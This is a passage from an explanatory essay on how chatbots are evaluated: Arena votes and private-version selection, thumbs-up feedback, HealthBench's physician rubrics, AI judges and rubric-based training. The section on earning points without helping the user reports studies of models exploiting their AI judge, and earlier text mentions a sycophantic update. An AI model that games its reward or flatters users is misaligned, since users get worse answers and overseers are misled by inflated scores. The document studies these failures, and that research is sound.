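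Li and colleagues caution that a longer reply may win because it is better, for instance by explaining each step. The correction would then remove credit the model deserved. The operators later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). None of these features measures whether a reply agrees with a user who is wrong.

### Choosing the best of 27

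In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release reached second place on Arena. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the site and tightened their rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

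Arena's operators objected in their reply that the margins of error overlapped. They did overlap, so the differences between scores could be due to chance, which makes choosing the higher score misleading. The margins imply that chance errors have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. With errors of that size, the better of two identical copies will score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

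Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested gains of 50 to 100 points. The operators replied that those figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. They estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

New votes remove the luck, but not any real advantage a version has in pleasing voters. The operators see that advantage as a benefit, writing in a statement reported by The Decoder that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on how well the votes reflect what people need from a chatbot.

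Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators pointed out that an AI had judged this test, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

Arena still lets companies test several versions privately, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a company releases one of them, that version's score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Since May 2026, Arena has also turned ordinary chats into comparisons and counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so the scoring formula now corrects for both.

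Arena has also begun to measure things that a vote may miss. According to its *Product Changelog*, it added a ranking that includes factual accuracy in July 2026 and an index of unauthorised actions and deceptive behaviour by AI agents in October.

### The case for user feedback

User feedback is plentiful. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and Arena has collected more than 82 million votes. No company could pay annotators to judge that many conversations. Users also ask about problems they really have, and they know better than anyone whether a reply answered the question they meant to ask. For matters of taste, such as the tone of a birthday message, their approval is close to what the developer wants to measure.

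Users can also catch failures that testers miss. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but after two days of monitoring people's use of the update and their feedback, the company knew it had a problem. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, and notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, is more wary. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. One compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to find replies that need investigation, without rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings. Even that could discourage frankness if the model learned to avoid every reply that annoys someone, so a person would have to check whether the reply was at fault. Written complaints make this easier because, unlike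 clicks, they can include a reason. The forum user who objected to being called divine told OpenAI what was wrong with the reply.

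## Expert checklists and AI judges in place of one overall question

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and votes don't record the reasons for a judgement. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly paid professionals to write those reasons down in advance as a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. A person or, often, an AI model then checks the criteria one by one.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the commercial reason for using expert checklists. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software was an exception, because a computer can test whether a program runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write one.

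### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well a chatbot answers health questions. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. A language model generated most of the conversations, so they may lack the odd phrasing, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients.

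Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total.

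Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 of the questions into Google and scored the AI summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries received 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, a difference that a single overall rating would have hidden.

### A worked example

A user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) quotes from or describes 32 criteria in a training rubric for this question, and four of them appear below. The two answers are invented.

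Answer A is warm and well written. It links the pain to the crash, explains how whiplash strains the neck and how a seat belt can bruise the abdomen, and adds that there could be other causes. It doesn't mention when to go to hospital. Answer B is short and blunt. It says that several injuries, including internal bleeding, can cause such pain after a crash, and tells the user to get emergency help for fainting, a swollen abdomen or numb limbs.

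| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists specific urgent warning signs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Does not present one diagnosis as certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Says that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 24 (71%) | 27 (79%) |

Suppose 65 of 100 people without medical training prefer answer A to answer B because A is friendlier and explains more. A reward model that learns from their choices will score A higher by ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62. Someone who has never thought of internal bleeding is unlikely to notice that A doesn't warn about it. Anyone can notice the omission when asked "Does the answer list urgent warning signs?", because whoever wrote that question has already done the medical thinking.

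However, B leads by only three points on this rubric. If a fifth criterion gave 4 points for explaining medical terms and only A met it, A would win by 28 to 27 despite omitting the warning.

### How well the AI judge agrees with physicians

HealthBench uses the AI model GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the model's decisions, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" from 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

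OpenAI measured agreement using macro-F1. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. The physicians gave "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always gave "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

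GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, it scored 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians judged against one another. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. But the check covered only 34 general criteria that several physicians had approved. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation and were not checked.

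Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though only slightly, because missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

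The criteria can also be questionable. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. An AI did most of the matching, and a physician may have good reason to depart from a guideline, so some of the 28 may not be mistakes.

### Training on rubric scores

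Developers can also use a rubric score as the reward in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on medical and scientific questions. For each question, an AI model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria and marked each one as essential (weight 1), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers in one of two ways. It either checked every criterion separately, which gave the reward

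r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria),

or read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall. Compared with training on the same judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. These are relative gains, not percentage points.

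A further experiment with HealthBench's questions helps to explain the improvement:

| What the AI judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced almost two-thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics written by physicians were no better for training than those written by an AI, as long as the AI had a good answer to work from.

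Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics only with an AI's overall ratings, not with people's. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench test, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. This can't explain the gain on the science questions, which have fixed answers, but that gain was smaller.

### Earning points without helping the user

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models learn to exploit the judge. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they worked at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. One AI judge supplied the rewards, and three stronger models checked its verdicts.

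With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. In 36% of the judge's errors across all the training runs, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, although the judge's instructions required every part. With a stronger judge, the share of rejected medical credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

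Even the stronger judge could score answers only on what the rubric covered. When the three checkers compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The content of the rubrics probably explains this. In a sample of them, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

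*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how the points are added up. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the general criteria that physicians had agreed on, which training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from going.

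The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rephrasing an answer.

Their remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. In the car accident example, suppose the warning signs and the uncertain diagnosis form one group worth 19 points. With the fifth criterion included, answer A now gets 19 points and B gets 27, so explaining medical terms no longer makes up for the missing warning. In the experiment, grouping criteria this way and describing what would make an answer fail each group raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8,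 still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

A limit that shortened answers by 42% barely improved the score, so length was not the whole cause. Training the model to imitate good answers, with no rubric reward, raised its score on the physicians' criteria above the original. But all these scores came from AI judges, and they differed on how far the score fell, with one measuring a drop of 28 points and a second a drop of 8.

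Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't always train on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

### The same tweets in twelve task designs

An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, but its answers still depend on how someone sets up the task. Reiter and colleagues showed this in September 2026 with the 3,000 tweets from the five-version questionnaire on offensive language and hate speech. They gave the tweets to seven AI models in 12 designs, three times each. The designs varied in three ways:

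- The models answered both questions in one request, in either order, or in separate requests.
- They saw one tweet at a time or six.
- They gave only labels or also stated how confident they were.

The definitions stayed the same throughout. The researchers measured agreement by kappa, which can be read like Krippendorff's alpha:

| Comparison | Typical agreement |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
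| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design, but a developer who only repeated one design would have thought the labels very reliable. The choice of model accounts for part of this range, since the average share was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

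Showing models six tweets at once lowered the share they labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. It raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Asking for a confidence score raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points. The scores did a poor job of flagging unreliable labels, because they matched a model's agreement with itself much better than its agreement with people.

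People's reactions to a design did not predict the models' reactions. Putting both questions together led human annotators to call fewer tweets offensive, but it raised the share of tweets that models called offensive by 2.7 percentage points when they answered the offensive-language question first. Developers therefore have to test a design on the model that will do the judging.

Reiter and colleagues did not change the wording, and doing so could add further variation. They also studied two notoriously vague categories. A criterion such as "lists urgent warning signs" leaves less room for interpretation, though a judge must still decide whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" is enough. Mahmoud and colleagues found errors on criteria with several parts, which suggests that AI judges can misapply even fairly explicit wording.

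### The people who write the criteria

Companies that sell data to AI developers recruit people for much of this work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment service, and it changed its business when AI developers kept asking it for experts. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

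Pay varies widely. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Contractors on Musen, a project that Mercor ran for Meta, earned $21 an hour.

Mercor ended Musen in November 2025, citing "project scope changes". It then offered contractors a new project at $16 an hour, according to Ngo (2025) in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and several said Mercor had recently told them the project would last until the end of the year. According to *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, a Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong.

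A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya had a similar experience. Mercor hired her to write questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but nobody told her whose AI the project was for or what it was meant to achieve. After two days the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

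Mercor offered her the next job on a Sunday evening, and an online training session began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This time she had to judge chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

These conditions could plausibly damage the data. Someone who doesn't know what a chatbot is for has to guess which criteria matter most, and someone rushing to earn money before a project ends has reason to accept the first verdict that looks reasonable. When a project ends suddenly, the company may lose what its workers learned from difficult cases. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure, inadequate training, unpaid training time and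 loss of access to work among their problems. However, these accounts describe working conditions and don't measure their effect on label quality. To measure that, a company would need to randomly assign similar people to different deadlines or instructions and compare their labels.

Discarding unusable answers can also make cheap labels expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked 41 crowd workers whether "they" referred to one person or several. They had to discard the answers of 23 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than those from crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

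### When annotators use AI

Workers under pressure can also ask a chatbot for the answer. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers in a small experiment had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

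The two figures do not show a trend, because one is an estimate for a single writing task and the other relies on people's own reports. Some people may not admit to using AI, so the true share on Prolific could be higher. Neither figure applies directly to tasks that need only a click, where a chatbot saves less effort.

Using AI this way can lead annotators to make the same error. Suppose five annotators each answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 34% chance of copying the same chatbot's answer. Otherwise they answer independently and are right 70% of the time. If the chatbot is right, each annotator is right with probability 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.7 ≈ 0.80, and the majority is right 94% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong, each annotator is right with probability 0.66 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46, and the majority is right only 43% of the time. Without copying, the majority would be right 84% of the time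 in either case.

If the chatbot is usually right, copying its answers makes the labels more accurate overall. But companies often pay for human answers to find out where an AI is wrong, and copied answers hide those cases. They also make an AI judge look better than it is, because some of the "human" verdicts used to check it may have come from a similar model.
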